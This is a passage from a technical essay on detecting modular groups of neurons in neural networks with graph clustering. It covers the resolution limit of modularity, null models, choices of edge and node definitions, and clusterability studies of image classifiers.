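Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious defect in this procedure. A node may leave a community even if it was the only link between two parts of that community. Each remaining node may still be best placed where it is, so the two parts stay together. After the collapse, the algorithm can no longer separate them. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Before the collapse, their Leiden algorithm splits each community into well-connected pieces. It then collapses each piece separately, so that later rounds can move the pieces apart. They proved that every community it returns is connected. Leiden chooses some of its merges at random, favouring larger gains, so two runs on the same graph can differ.

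### The resolution limit

Leiden fixes problems with the search, but not with the score Q. Merging two groups A and B raises Q whenever the number of edges between them exceeds d_A·d_B/2m, the number expected by chance under the configuration model. If the graph grows while A and B stay the same size, m grows and this number eventually falls below 1. A single edge between A and B is then enough for merging them to raise Q.

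*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) demonstrates the problem on a ring of cliques, which are groups whose nodes are all linked to each other. Each clique is joined to the next by one edge. If each clique has s nodes, pairing neighbouring cliques gives a higher Q than keeping them separate once there are more than s(s − 1) + 2 cliques. For triangles, the limit is eight, so enlarging the ring past that point makes pairing score higher even though the triangles themselves are unchanged. In a ring of ten triangles, the natural division has Q = 0.65, while merging them into five pairs gives 0.675.

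More generally, Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that modularity can miss groups with fewer than about √(m/2) internal edges, where m is the number of edges in the graph. In a graph with a million edges, that is about 707. Maximizing modularity could therefore merge two sets of 38 neurons joined by a single edge, even if every pair of neurons within each set were connected, giving each set 703 internal edges. Some weighted graphs don't have this problem. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) took a ring of cliques and spread each clique's outside weight evenly over all the others. Merging cliques then never increased modularity, because the weight between any two cliques shrank as the graph grew, as the configuration model predicts.

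The Constant Potts Model (CPM) replaces the comparison with chance by a fixed threshold. It maximises

H = Σ_c [e_c − γ·n_c(n_c − 1)/2],

where n_c is the number of nodes in group c and γ is a resolution parameter that the researcher chooses. A group gains by its internal edges and pays γ for each pair of nodes it contains. The natural split of the two triangles scores 6 − 6γ, a single group of six scores 7 − 15γ, and six separate nodes score 0. The triangles therefore come out as two groups whenever γ is between 1/9 and 1. The lower limit is the density of edges between them (one edge out of nine possible), and the upper limit is the density inside them.

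Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proved in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* that the CPM has no resolution limit, in that if a division is optimal for the whole graph, any selection of its groups is also optimal for the subgraph containing only their nodes. In a ring of triangles, neighbours merge only if γ is below 1/9, however long the ring is. But someone still has to choose γ, and one value applies to the whole graph, which is awkward if some groups are much denser than others. Adding a resolution parameter to Q doesn't solve this either. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) shows that Q tends both to merge small groups and to break up large ones, and that tuning the parameter to avoid both seems basically impossible in realistic networks.

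### High scores without groups, and many ways to get them

A common rule of thumb, which Fortunato and Barthélemy repeat, treats a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of groups, but random graphs can also pass this test. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered graphs of 200 nodes in which each pair has an edge with probability 0.02, independently of all other pairs. A group of 28 or 29 nodes chosen at random would contain about eight edges on average. But such a graph can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 internal edges each, which gives a Q of about 0.49 by their formula. There are so many possible divisions that some fit the graph's accidental clumps very well, and the algorithm searches for those divisions.

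Graphs with no randomness can have an even higher Q. Every node in a plain ring is in the same position as every other, but Guimerà and colleagues calculated that a ring of S nodes has a maximum Q of about 1 − 2/√S. A ring of 100 nodes reaches 0.8 when cut into ten arcs. The maximum tends to rise with graph size, so comparing Q between networks of different sizes is also misleading.

Even when groups exist, other divisions may score almost as well as the best one. Good and colleagues showed that if a graph has k similar groups with few edges between them, merging two of the groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine such groups, or 524,288 for 20 groups, and many of these score close to the maximum. The best division gets harder to pick out as the graph becomes more modular.

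These divisions can disagree even about the largest groups. Good and colleagues tested this on the network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges in its largest connected part. They collected high-scoring divisions, kept the nine largest groups in each and merged the rest. The average difference between divisions fell by only 0.05%, so nearly all the disagreement concerned the largest groups. A researcher who runs the algorithm once and names the largest groups may be describing one of many incompatible divisions.

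### Cutting up a continuum

Spectral clustering has a similar weakness when the nodes vary gradually and form no groups. The simplest case is a chain, where each node has an edge to the next. Its Laplacian eigenvectors are cosine waves. *Evolution of Conditional Entropy for Diffusion Dynamics on Graphs* (2025) shows that, for a chain of N nodes, eigenvector r has an entry proportional to cos(πr(j − ½)/N) at node j and an eigenvalue of 2 − 2cos(πr/N), where r runs from 0 to N − 1. *How can we naturally order and organize graph Laplacian eigenvectors?* (2018) notes that the normalised Laplacian of a chain also has cosine eigenvectors.

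With six nodes, the second eigenvector is (0.56, 0.41, 0.15, −0.15, −0.41, −0.56). It declines steadily from one end to the other, but k-means with k = 2 still cuts the chain in the middle. With k = 3, it returns three pairs. The scores don't give the chain away either:

| | Two triangles | Chain of six |
|---|---|---|
| Second-lowest eigenvalue of L | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Normalised cut of the middle split | 0.29 | 0.40 |
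| Q of the middle split | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The chain has the lower second eigenvalue, which by itself would suggest a cleaner division than between the triangles.

Plotting each node's value in the second eigenvector against its value in the third gives a horseshoe-shaped curve, which k-means divides into k stretches. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained where such curves come from, using 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives. They defined the distance between two members as how often they disagreed, calculated it for each pair of 401 members over 669 votes, discounted the larger distances, and placed the members by the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. Diaconis et al. proved that the eigenvectors are approximately sine and cosine waves in a model where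 members of each party are evenly spaced along a line and only distances between near neighbours are reliable.

Their method, multidimensional scaling, isn't spectral clustering, but it uses eigenvectors in a similar way. The House data contain both separate groups and a continuous ordering. The first eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 0.132, separates the parties. The next two, with eigenvalues of 0.0076 and 0.0063, mostly order the members within each party. A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters would recover the parties, but one set to find six would probably cut each party's continuous ordering at arbitrary points, and its output would look just as definite.

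### Null models

Researchers usually guard against these problems with a null model. They generate many randomised graphs that keep some properties of the real one, run the same algorithm on each, and check how often the randomised graphs score as well as the real one. Any grouping that follows from those properties alone will also appear in the randomised graphs, so what a high score can mean depends on which properties the null model keeps fixed.

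The two triangles are small enough to work this out exactly. Seven edges can be placed among six nodes in 6,435 ways. Only 90 of these graphs can be split with a Q of 0.357 or more, and all 90 are two triangles joined by an edge. The probability of a Q this high is therefore 1.4% under a null model that keeps only the number of edges, so the split looks significant by the usual 5% standard. If the null model also keeps each node's degree, only 54 graphs are possible, and six of them are joined triangles. The probability is then 11%, and the split is not significant.

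| Null model | What it keeps | What it randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | number of nodes and edges | which pairs have an edge |
| Configuration model | each node's degree | who its neighbours are |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | layer sizes and each layer's set of weights | which neurons each weight connects |
| Only non-zero weights shuffled | also which connections exist | how strong each connection is |
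| Random correlation matrix | the constraints that all correlations obey | which units vary together |
| Spatial null model | the effect of distance on edges | everything else about the edges |

For neural networks, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer. If a trained network is more clustered than its shuffled versions, its weight distribution and number of zero weights can't fully explain the clustering. An earlier version of that work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), also shuffled only the non-zero weights, in small networks that had most of their connections removed during training. These networks were more clustered than the fully shuffled ones, so part of the grouping came from which connections had survived. The trained networks were more clustered than both. The full shuffle alone could not have separated the effect of which connections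 survived from the effect of how the remaining weights were arranged.

Graphs built from correlations need more care because they are full of triangles even when there are no groups. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.8 with neuron B, and B has one of 0.8 with C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.28. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) recommends comparing these graphs with ones derived from random correlation matrices, since an ordinary random graph lacks these dependencies. Null models designed for correlation matrices can still fail. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested two earlier ones on matrices that had been randomised except for each node's total correlation, and both led to "significant" communities in every dataset. It is usually safest to randomise the raw activations and repeat the whole analysis,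 including building the graph.

The distance between nodes can matter just as much. In *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014), null models that accounted for distance often left a single large community. The same problem arises with brain maps, where nearby places tend to be alike.

### Eigenvalue gaps, repeated runs and block models

To choose the number of groups, von Luxburg recommends looking for a k such that the first k eigenvalues are very small and the next is much larger. A large gap also means that small changes to the graph barely affect the space spanned by the first k eigenvectors. The two triangles have eigenvalues 0, 0.44 and then 3, which correctly suggests two groups. In a long chain, the low eigenvalues grow roughly in the proportions 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, with no obvious cutoff. In von Luxburg's examples, the test works for well-separated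 clusters but becomes less effective as they overlap, which is when researchers need it most.

Another check is to repeat the clustering with different random seeds or different samples of data and see whether the same groups appear. If they don't, the individual groups aren't reliable enough to interpret, though pairs of nodes that nearly always end up together may still be informative. Good and colleagues suggest combining many high-scoring divisions for this reason. Agreement between runs is limited evidence of real groups, because a graph without groups can also give a perfectly stable result. For example, spectral clustering with k = 2 cuts a chain in the middle every time.

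A stochastic block model instead describes how the graph might have arisen. Each node belongs to a class, and each pair of nodes has an edge with a probability that depends only on their two classes. With one class, the model is a random graph in which every pair is equally likely to have an edge. *Uncertainty quantification in the stochastic block model with an unknown number of classes* (2020) tests whether a graph has communities by comparing the probability of the one-class model with that of the alternatives. This test can therefore conclude that a graph has no groups, whereas spectral clustering with a fixed k above 1 always divides the graph.

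The test gives sensible results on the small examples. In a simple version, edges have one probability within classes and another between them, and every probability and every division of the six nodes into two groups is equally likely in advance. Averaged over all 31 divisions, the two-class model makes the joined triangles about 6.1 times as probable as the one-class model does. For the chain of six, the ratio is only 1.1, so the data give almost no reason to prefer two classes. Averaging keeps the test from favoring two classes merely because one of the many possible divisions fits well.

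*A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) notes that block models too can have a resolution limit, which a hierarchical version overcomes. Block models also assume that edges are independent given the classes, which is false for graphs built from correlations. And a graph can have no groups yet fit the one-class model, which describes a random graph, poorly. For example, in a long chain where each node also has edges to several of its nearest neighbours on both sides, almost all edges join nearby nodes. This would be extremely unlikely in a random graph, so a model with many classes fits much better by cutting the chain into stretches. Rejecting the one-class model therefore doesn't show that a graph has groups, because the graph could be a continuum.

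## What an edge between two units should measure

A clustering algorithm uses only the edge weights a researcher gives it. If those weights measure how often two units are active on the same inputs, the resulting groups are sets of units that tend to be active together, and a better algorithm or a stricter null model won't change what the groups represent. The edge weights therefore have to measure the relationship the researcher is asking about, and definitions that sound similar can give opposite answers.

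### The seven days of the week

Suppose a language model has seven features, one for each day of the week, and each is active only on the token for its own day. No two are ever active on the same token, so a graph that counts joint activity gives every pair a weight of zero. Weighting edges by correlation hardly helps. If each feature is either on or off, and is on for a share p of tokens, two of them have covariance −p² and each has variance p(1 − p), so their correlation is −p/(1 − p). For features active on one token in 5,000, this is −0.0002, almost the same as the zero correlation between unrelated features.

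The correlation also depends on the dataset. If the dataset contains only weekday tokens, p is 1/7 and every pair has a correlation of −1/6. A researcher who takes absolute values would find an edge between every pair of days.

To work out which day comes three days after Friday, a model needs to treat the seven days as alternatives in one calculation. An edge based on effects could capture this, depending on which effects it compares. On questions about "three days after", a Monday feature should promote "Thursday" and a Tuesday feature should promote "Friday", so comparing the words they promote would separate the two features. If the same later units do the calculation for every day, comparing the units that the features feed would join them.

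Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such units in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers 92% of weekday questions correctly when the count is at most seven days. To answer them, 28 neurons in layer 18 add two ordinary numbers, and later layers convert the sum into a day. The model does not compute the answer by moving around a circle, even though its activations at the day's token arrange the seven days in one. The same neurons are also used for months, hours and plain addition. To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's activity from questions such as "what month is six months after August?" into unrelated addition prompts. August is month 8, so the expected output was 14. In over 60% of such cases the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month.

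These 28 neurons form groups that correspond to parts of the arithmetic. Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period such as 2, 5 or 10 (a neuron with period 10 follows the last digit). A graph of effects that joined the weekdays would therefore probably join them to months and numbers too. A co-activation graph would scatter the weekdays, and neither graph would produce a group for weekdays alone.

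### Six kinds of edge

| Edge between A and B | Strong when | For the seven weekday features |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A feeds B through a large weight | no edge, if all seven are in one layer |
| Co-occurrence count | A and B are active on the same inputs | zero |
| Correlation | A and B rise and fall together | almost zero |
| Partial correlation | A and B rise and fall together when the other units are held fixed | almost zero |
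| Gradient similarity | small changes to A and B alter the same later values | strong if they feed the same later units |
| Co-attribution | A and B both contribute to the output on the same inputs | zero, since an inactive feature contributes nothing |

Some of these measures depend on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. But if edges are measured by weight, those into the neuron become ten times stronger and those out of it ten times weaker. The neuron's covariance with other units rises tenfold, and the gradient of the output with respect to its activation falls tenfold. Correlations and co-occurrence counts don't change. Neither do attributions that multiply activation by gradient, because the two changes cancel.

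Correlation also links units that are related only through a third unit. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between neurons A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. The partial correlation between A and C with B held fixed is (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(0.6 × 0.6) = 0, so B accounts for all of the correlation between A and C. Partial correlation can remove too much when units are redundant. If the layer contains a near-copy of A, holding the copy fixed removes most of what A shares with other units.

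A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which may differ greatly from the effect of a large one. Suppose B equals A until A reaches 1, and B stays at 1 for larger A. When A is 2, the gradient of B with respect to A is 0, even though B would be 0 if A were 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as A rises from 0 to its actual value, then multiplies the average by that value. Here the average is ½ and A is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals A's contribution to B.

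On language models, Arora and colleagues got better results from a method that needs less computation, which freezes the network's nonlinear steps at their current values and takes a single gradient. They also compared two definitions of an edge from one neuron to another. The total effect includes routes through neurons in between, while the direct effect excludes them. They tested both on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution, they kept only the strongest edges and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Direct effects did better, preserving over 80% of it with about 100,000 edges, though that is still a lot of edges for one rule of grammar.

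### Similar inputs and similar effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether different ways of measuring edges lead to the same groups. They used small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of three common techniques against overfitting: L1 and L2 penalties on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They discarded 21 networks with an accuracy below 80%, which left 249, and added 500 untrained networks for comparison.

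They defined the similarity between two neurons in four ways. Two of these look upstream, at how inputs drive the neurons:

- the covariance of their activations over the test images
- the match between their gradients with respect to the pixels, which is large if the same pixels affect both

The other two look downstream, at what the neurons do to the output:

- the match between their effects on the ten output values
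- the second derivative of the loss with respect to both activations, which measures how far the effect of one depends on the other

Lange and colleagues averaged each measure over the images and took its absolute value. They also made a normalised version of each to remove differences in scale between neurons, giving eight measures in all. For each measure and each hidden layer, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score Q, and they compared the resulting groupings.

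Groupings from upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did groupings from downstream measures, but upstream and downstream groupings of the same neurons agreed little. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. The upstream measures agreed with each other only after training, whereas much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already there in untrained networks.

Some of that early agreement probably follows from the algebra. The outputs are a linear function of the second hidden layer, so the match between the effects of two neurons in that layer is the overlap between their outgoing weights. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, which makes the second derivative under the usual cross-entropy loss roughly a tenth of the same overlap. Two downstream measures can therefore agree before the network has learned anything, so their agreement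 is weak evidence that the groups are real.

Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures, while the number of groups hardly changed. Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. They concluded that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave like near-copies, presumably so that one can replace another. This raises Q. For example, suppose four neurons form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.4 within each pair and 0.1 between neurons from different pairs. Splitting them into the pairs gives Q = 0.17. If the similarity within pairs rises to 0.9, Q rises to 0.32, although there are still two pairs with the same functions as before. A higher Q therefore doesn't mean that a network has divided its task into more parts, though near-copies may well have the same function, as the six "an" neurons in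 Llama-3.1-8B largely do.

The networks in this study are tiny, and Lange and colleagues note that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution. Later work on Llama-3.1-8B is relevant to the choice between inputs and effects, though it isn't a replication because it doesn't compare complete groupings. Shilov and colleagues built communities from one million prompts, using eight different scores to select the five most important neurons per layer on each prompt. They counted the test prompts on which at least one community passed their ablation tests in at least one layer. As a baseline, they used a shuffled version of their main communities that kept each one's size and layers.

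| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Communities of neurons that were merely very active did no better than shuffled ones. The ablation tests favour scores that use the gradient because they measure effects on the output, but those are the effects a researcher looking for modules cares about. The same attribution score also identifies the arithmetic neurons. The 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest scores on weekday questions included 14 of the 15 that Shilov and colleagues took from the earlier work as the reference set for weekdays.

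The two kinds of similarity can give a single neuron different neighbors. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Upstream edges might link it to neurons for computer security or scripture, while downstream edges would link it to others that promote "John".

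### Units that coincide by chance

Two units that are often active will often coincide, even if they are unrelated. Suppose neurons A and B each rank among the most important on 2 million of 10 million prompts. If they are independent, they should coincide on about 400,000 prompts. Neurons C and D each rank that high on only 1,000 prompts, so by chance they should coincide on an average of 0.1. If the actual counts are 400,500 for A and B and 5 for C and D, a graph of raw counts has a huge edge between A and B and almost none between C and D, even though only C and D coincide far more often than chance predicts.

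A z-score corrects for this by subtracting the expected count and dividing by its standard deviation. Let n₁ and n₂ be the two neurons' totals over N prompts. If one shuffles which prompts each neuron ranks high on, the expected overlap is n₁n₂/N and its variance is

n₁n₂(N − n₁)(N − n₂) / (N²(N − 1)).

The standard deviation is about 506 for A and B and 0.32 for C and D, which gives z-scores of about 1 and 15.5. Shilov and colleagues kept an edge only if its z-score was at least 8 and the two neurons coincided on at least five prompts. With this version of the z-score, their rule would drop the edge between A and B and keep the one between C and D. The minimum count is necessary because neurons that very rarely rank high produce extreme z-scores. Two neurons that rank high on ten prompts each would have a z-score of about 316 after a single coincidence.

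A high z-score shows that an association is unlikely to be chance, not that it is strong. This version of the score equals the correlation between the two on–off records multiplied by √(N − 1), where N is the number of prompts. With 10 million prompts, a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of just 0.0025. The correction also assumes that, without a specific link between two neurons, every prompt is equally likely to involve each of them. But real text has topics, so two neurons that matter mainly in mathematical text will coincide far more often than this assumption predicts, even if one handles brackets and the other handles multiplication.

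### What happens to the sign

Most clustering methods need positive edges, so researchers often discard signs. Lange and colleagues took absolute values, and Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their attribution, regardless of whether they supported or opposed the predicted token. Discarding signs helps when units that inhibit each other belong to one mechanism, as in the dog-head circuit of InceptionV1. But units in the same group may then push in opposite directions. Smoothness also becomes misleading. If two neurons have a correlation of −0.9 and their edge has a weight of 0.9, their normal behaviour counts as rough, because one tends to be high when the other is low.

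The order of averaging and removing the sign also matters. Suppose A raises B by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Lange and colleagues averaged the effects and then took the absolute value, which in this case gives 0 and hides a strong connection. Squaring the effects, averaging them and taking the square root gives 1.

In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts the vector it would otherwise add to the model's running state. The "John" neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative. Arora and colleagues therefore label the neurons in their circuits with a sign, and Cammarata counts the two poles of a neuron separately. Treating the poles as two nodes separates their opposite effects, but it also creates pairs of nodes that, like the weekdays, can never be active together.

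### How the edges depend on the basis

The nodes are also a choice, and the edges depend on it. A layer with two neurons produces a point in a plane, and any two perpendicular axes can describe that point. Suppose the neurons' activations x and y are independent, with variances of 4 and 1. Their correlation is 0, so there is no edge between them. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the nodes become u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. Both have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Their correlation is therefore 0.6, which gives the graph a strong edge even though the network is the same.

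Rotation can also remove edges. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most, and the resulting components are always uncorrelated. A correlation graph with principal components as nodes therefore has no edges, whatever the network does. Rotation also changes weights and gradients. It usually turns two separate blocks of weights into one dense block, so a researcher may find no clusters only because they chose the wrong axes.

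One response is to look for the axes that make the interactions as simple as possible. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) work backwards from a network's last layer. In each layer they first apply PCA, drop the directions in which the activations hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then compute the gradients of every feature in the following layer with respect to the remaining directions, over the whole dataset. A singular value decomposition of these gradients finds the directions that affect the next layer most, and these become the new axes. They also drop directions that have almost no effect, however much they vary, and scale the rest to reflect their importance. The basis therefore reflects both how inputs affect a layer and how that layer affects the next.

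The nodes of their graph are the new directions. To weight the edges, they compute integrated gradients on each input and take the root mean square, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. They then take logarithms of the edge weights and run the Leiden algorithm to look for modules.

In two small networks, a transformer trained on modular addition and a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the method isolated features relevant to the computation better than PCA. In the classifier, those features also had sparser interactions. In two small language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT-2 small, the features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and their interactions stayed relatively dense. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models.

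One possible reason is that the method allows at most one feature per dimension. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts because the network's features are perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. In that case, the right rotation would separate the features. But if a layer has more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, and one needs more nodes, such as SAE features.

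### Neurons or features as nodes

For MLP neurons, the architecture gives a reason to prefer one set of axes. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs would change what the network computes. The MLP then multiplies the activations by its output weights and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Nothing comparable singles out individual coordinates in the residual stream.

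Arora and colleagues found that, on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With their better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which is similar to what SAE features achieve. They note that earlier work usually compared SAE features with the output coordinates, so neurons looked weaker partly because of the baseline.

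Cammarata goes further and argues that neurons were never badly tangled. The best-known evidence for superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now says none do. Retraining the network with newer architectural techniques, at the same size and on the same data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

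If this is right, a neuron with several meanings is less of a problem for a graph, because its meanings are related and its edges should connect it to related units. Other work from late 2026 supports part of this argument. Tigges and colleagues grouped the circuits that each neuron takes part in and found that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest, though some have several unrelated ones. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This suggests that one can compare the effects of neurons in different layers by comparing their output vectors, which is useful for building graphs.

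Critics doubt how much follows from the essay. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton could be right even if most neurons are readable, because knowing what each neuron does still leaves open how they work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found contrary evidence in AlexNet, an older image classifier, where principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. That result may not carry over to newer architectures if Cammarata is right about why the deep layers of early classifiers were so messy.

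There is a case for using features even if neurons are readable. One neuron can contribute to many SAE features, whereas Leiden puts each neuron in a single group. When a concept is spread over fifty neurons, a graph of features can represent it with one node, while a graph of neurons has to recover it as a cluster. Trained methods also still do better at some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

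Features make a less stable graph than neurons, however, because they depend on how the researcher trained the SAE. In a larger SAE, one feature may split into several narrower ones that are seldom active together, so a co-activation graph can lose a group just because the researcher chose a larger SAE. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the graph has no node for any computation that depends on the missing part.

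The best choice of nodes may differ between parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition, meaning more features than dimensions, in the residual stream because it has a much greater need for compression. Linsefors expects no superposition in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This is a current belief, supported partly by work on toy models. If it is right, a graph could use neurons as nodes inside the MLPs and learned features as nodes in the residual stream, but it would still need edge strengths that are comparable across the two kinds of node.

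## Groups of neurons in image classifiers

Researchers first tried these methods extensively between 2017 and 2022, mostly on networks that classify small images. These networks are tiny compared with today's language models, but a researcher can train hundreds of them and compare the clusters in each with those in randomised copies.

### Neurons with similar connections

Neurons in the same layer of these networks are not connected to each other, so a densely connected group has to span several layers. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, instead grouped neurons within a layer if they had connections to much the same neurons in the layers before and after. They trained networks with an L1 penalty and treated a connection as present if its weight was above a threshold. They then fitted a probabilistic model, related to block models,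 in which all neurons in a group have similar chances of connecting to a given neuron in an adjacent layer.

For their main test, they generated data from three small, separate networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and trained a single network with 45 inputs and 45 outputs on the combined data. Their method divided the trained network into the three original parts. It still mostly succeeded when they added up to seven random bundles of connections between the parts, but not with eight or more.

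Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether more modular networks perform better. Over 300 training runs on data with three planted parts, networks with a higher modularity score Q made smaller errors on new data in eight of nine settings, with correlations between Q and error as strong as −0.61. The correlation disappeared when the inputs to the three parts depended strongly on each other. It was also close to zero (−0.03) for networks trained on statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities, which had no planted parts. The method still found interpretable groups in those networks, such as one that linked births, deaths and marriages to household numbers and migration, but Watanabe and colleagues acknowledged that they had no statistical test for whether such groups were real.

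Two papers extended the approach without adding such a test. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) describes each community by the inputs and outputs it is related to. In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) grouped neurons by their correlations with the inputs and outputs and arranged the groups in a tree, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance.

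### Absolute and relative clusterability

In 2021, Filan and colleagues made the missing comparison between a network and randomly shuffled versions of it. For an MLP, they made every neuron, input pixel and output a node, and weighted each edge by the absolute value of the corresponding network weight. They ran spectral clustering with 12 groups and calculated the normalised cut. A lower cut means that the network is more clusterable in absolute terms. They then made 50 random versions of the network by shuffling the weights within each layer, and clustered those in the same way. A network is relatively clusterable if its cut is lower than those of the shuffled versions, and a cut lower than all 50 corresponds to a p-value just under 0.02.

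The cut is the sum of the 12 groups' crossing probabilities, so dividing it by 12 gives the average share of a group's weight that leads to other groups. Twelve equal groups of random neurons would have a cut of about 11, since eleven twelfths of each group's weight would lead to other groups. Untrained MLPs scored between 10.2 and 10.4, because the algorithm finds groups that arise by chance. MLPs trained on MNIST with dropout and pruning averaged 8.35, so about 70% of a group's weight still led to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes similar networks as still rather monolithic in absolute terms.

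A network's absolute and relative clusterability can differ. Inception-V3, a large image classifier, has a very low cut of 2.91, but its shuffled versions score 2.94 because shuffling preserves the parallel branches that its designers built in. Nearly all of its clusterability therefore comes from the architecture rather than from what the network learned. An L1 penalty lowered the cut of MNIST networks to 9.06 before pruning, but their shuffled versions scored even lower, at 6.50. A likely reason is that L1 leaves only a few large weights, and shuffling them nearly disconnects some neurons, which then form their own groups and add little to the cut.

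### Which networks beat their shuffles

The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Filan and colleagues trained them on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with five runs for each setting. They measured each network before and after pruning, which set the smallest weights to zero until 90% of all weights were zero.

They also tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Here each node is a channel, which is the output of one filter at every position, and the weight of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights connecting two channels. The small convolutional networks had three layers of 64 channels. The larger ones were from the VGG family of deep classifiers and were trained on CIFAR-10.

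| Networks | Measurements in which the network beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|
| MLPs, no weight penalty | 40 of 40 |
| MLPs, L2 penalty | 7 of 20 |
| MLPs, L1 penalty | 0 of 20 |
| Small convolutional networks, before pruning | 13 of 40 |
| Small convolutional networks, after pruning | 0 of 40 |
| VGG, before pruning | 1 of 25 |
| VGG, after pruning, with dropout | 9 of 10 |
| VGG, after pruning, without dropout | 0 of 15 |

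Pruning lowered the cut of most MLPs, and dropout lowered it further. Dropout also raised modularity in the networks that Lange and colleagues studied. Neither technique helped the small convolutional networks much relative to the shuffles. Ten of the 13 successes among these convolutional networks came from networks trained with an L2 penalty, although the same penalty made MLPs less likely to succeed.

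Filan and colleagues also tested six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each had a lower cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions of itself, which is strong evidence that the arrangement of its weights isn't random. But the differences were small. The cut of ResNet-50 was 4.125, 1.4% below the average of 4.185 for its shuffled versions. This difference was statistically significant because the cuts of the shuffled versions hardly varied.

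Pruned MLPs gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups. With two groups, none of 40 networks did better than its shuffled versions, so whatever structure these networks have is not a division into two halves.

### What clusterability depends on

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network calculate different things independently. They tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image shows two narrowed MNIST digits side by side. In the "same" version, both digits are the same, and that digit is the label. In the "diff" version, the digits are random and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a 3 next to an 8 has the label 1. A network for the "diff" version could use one group of neurons to read the left digit and another to read the right, then combine the results.

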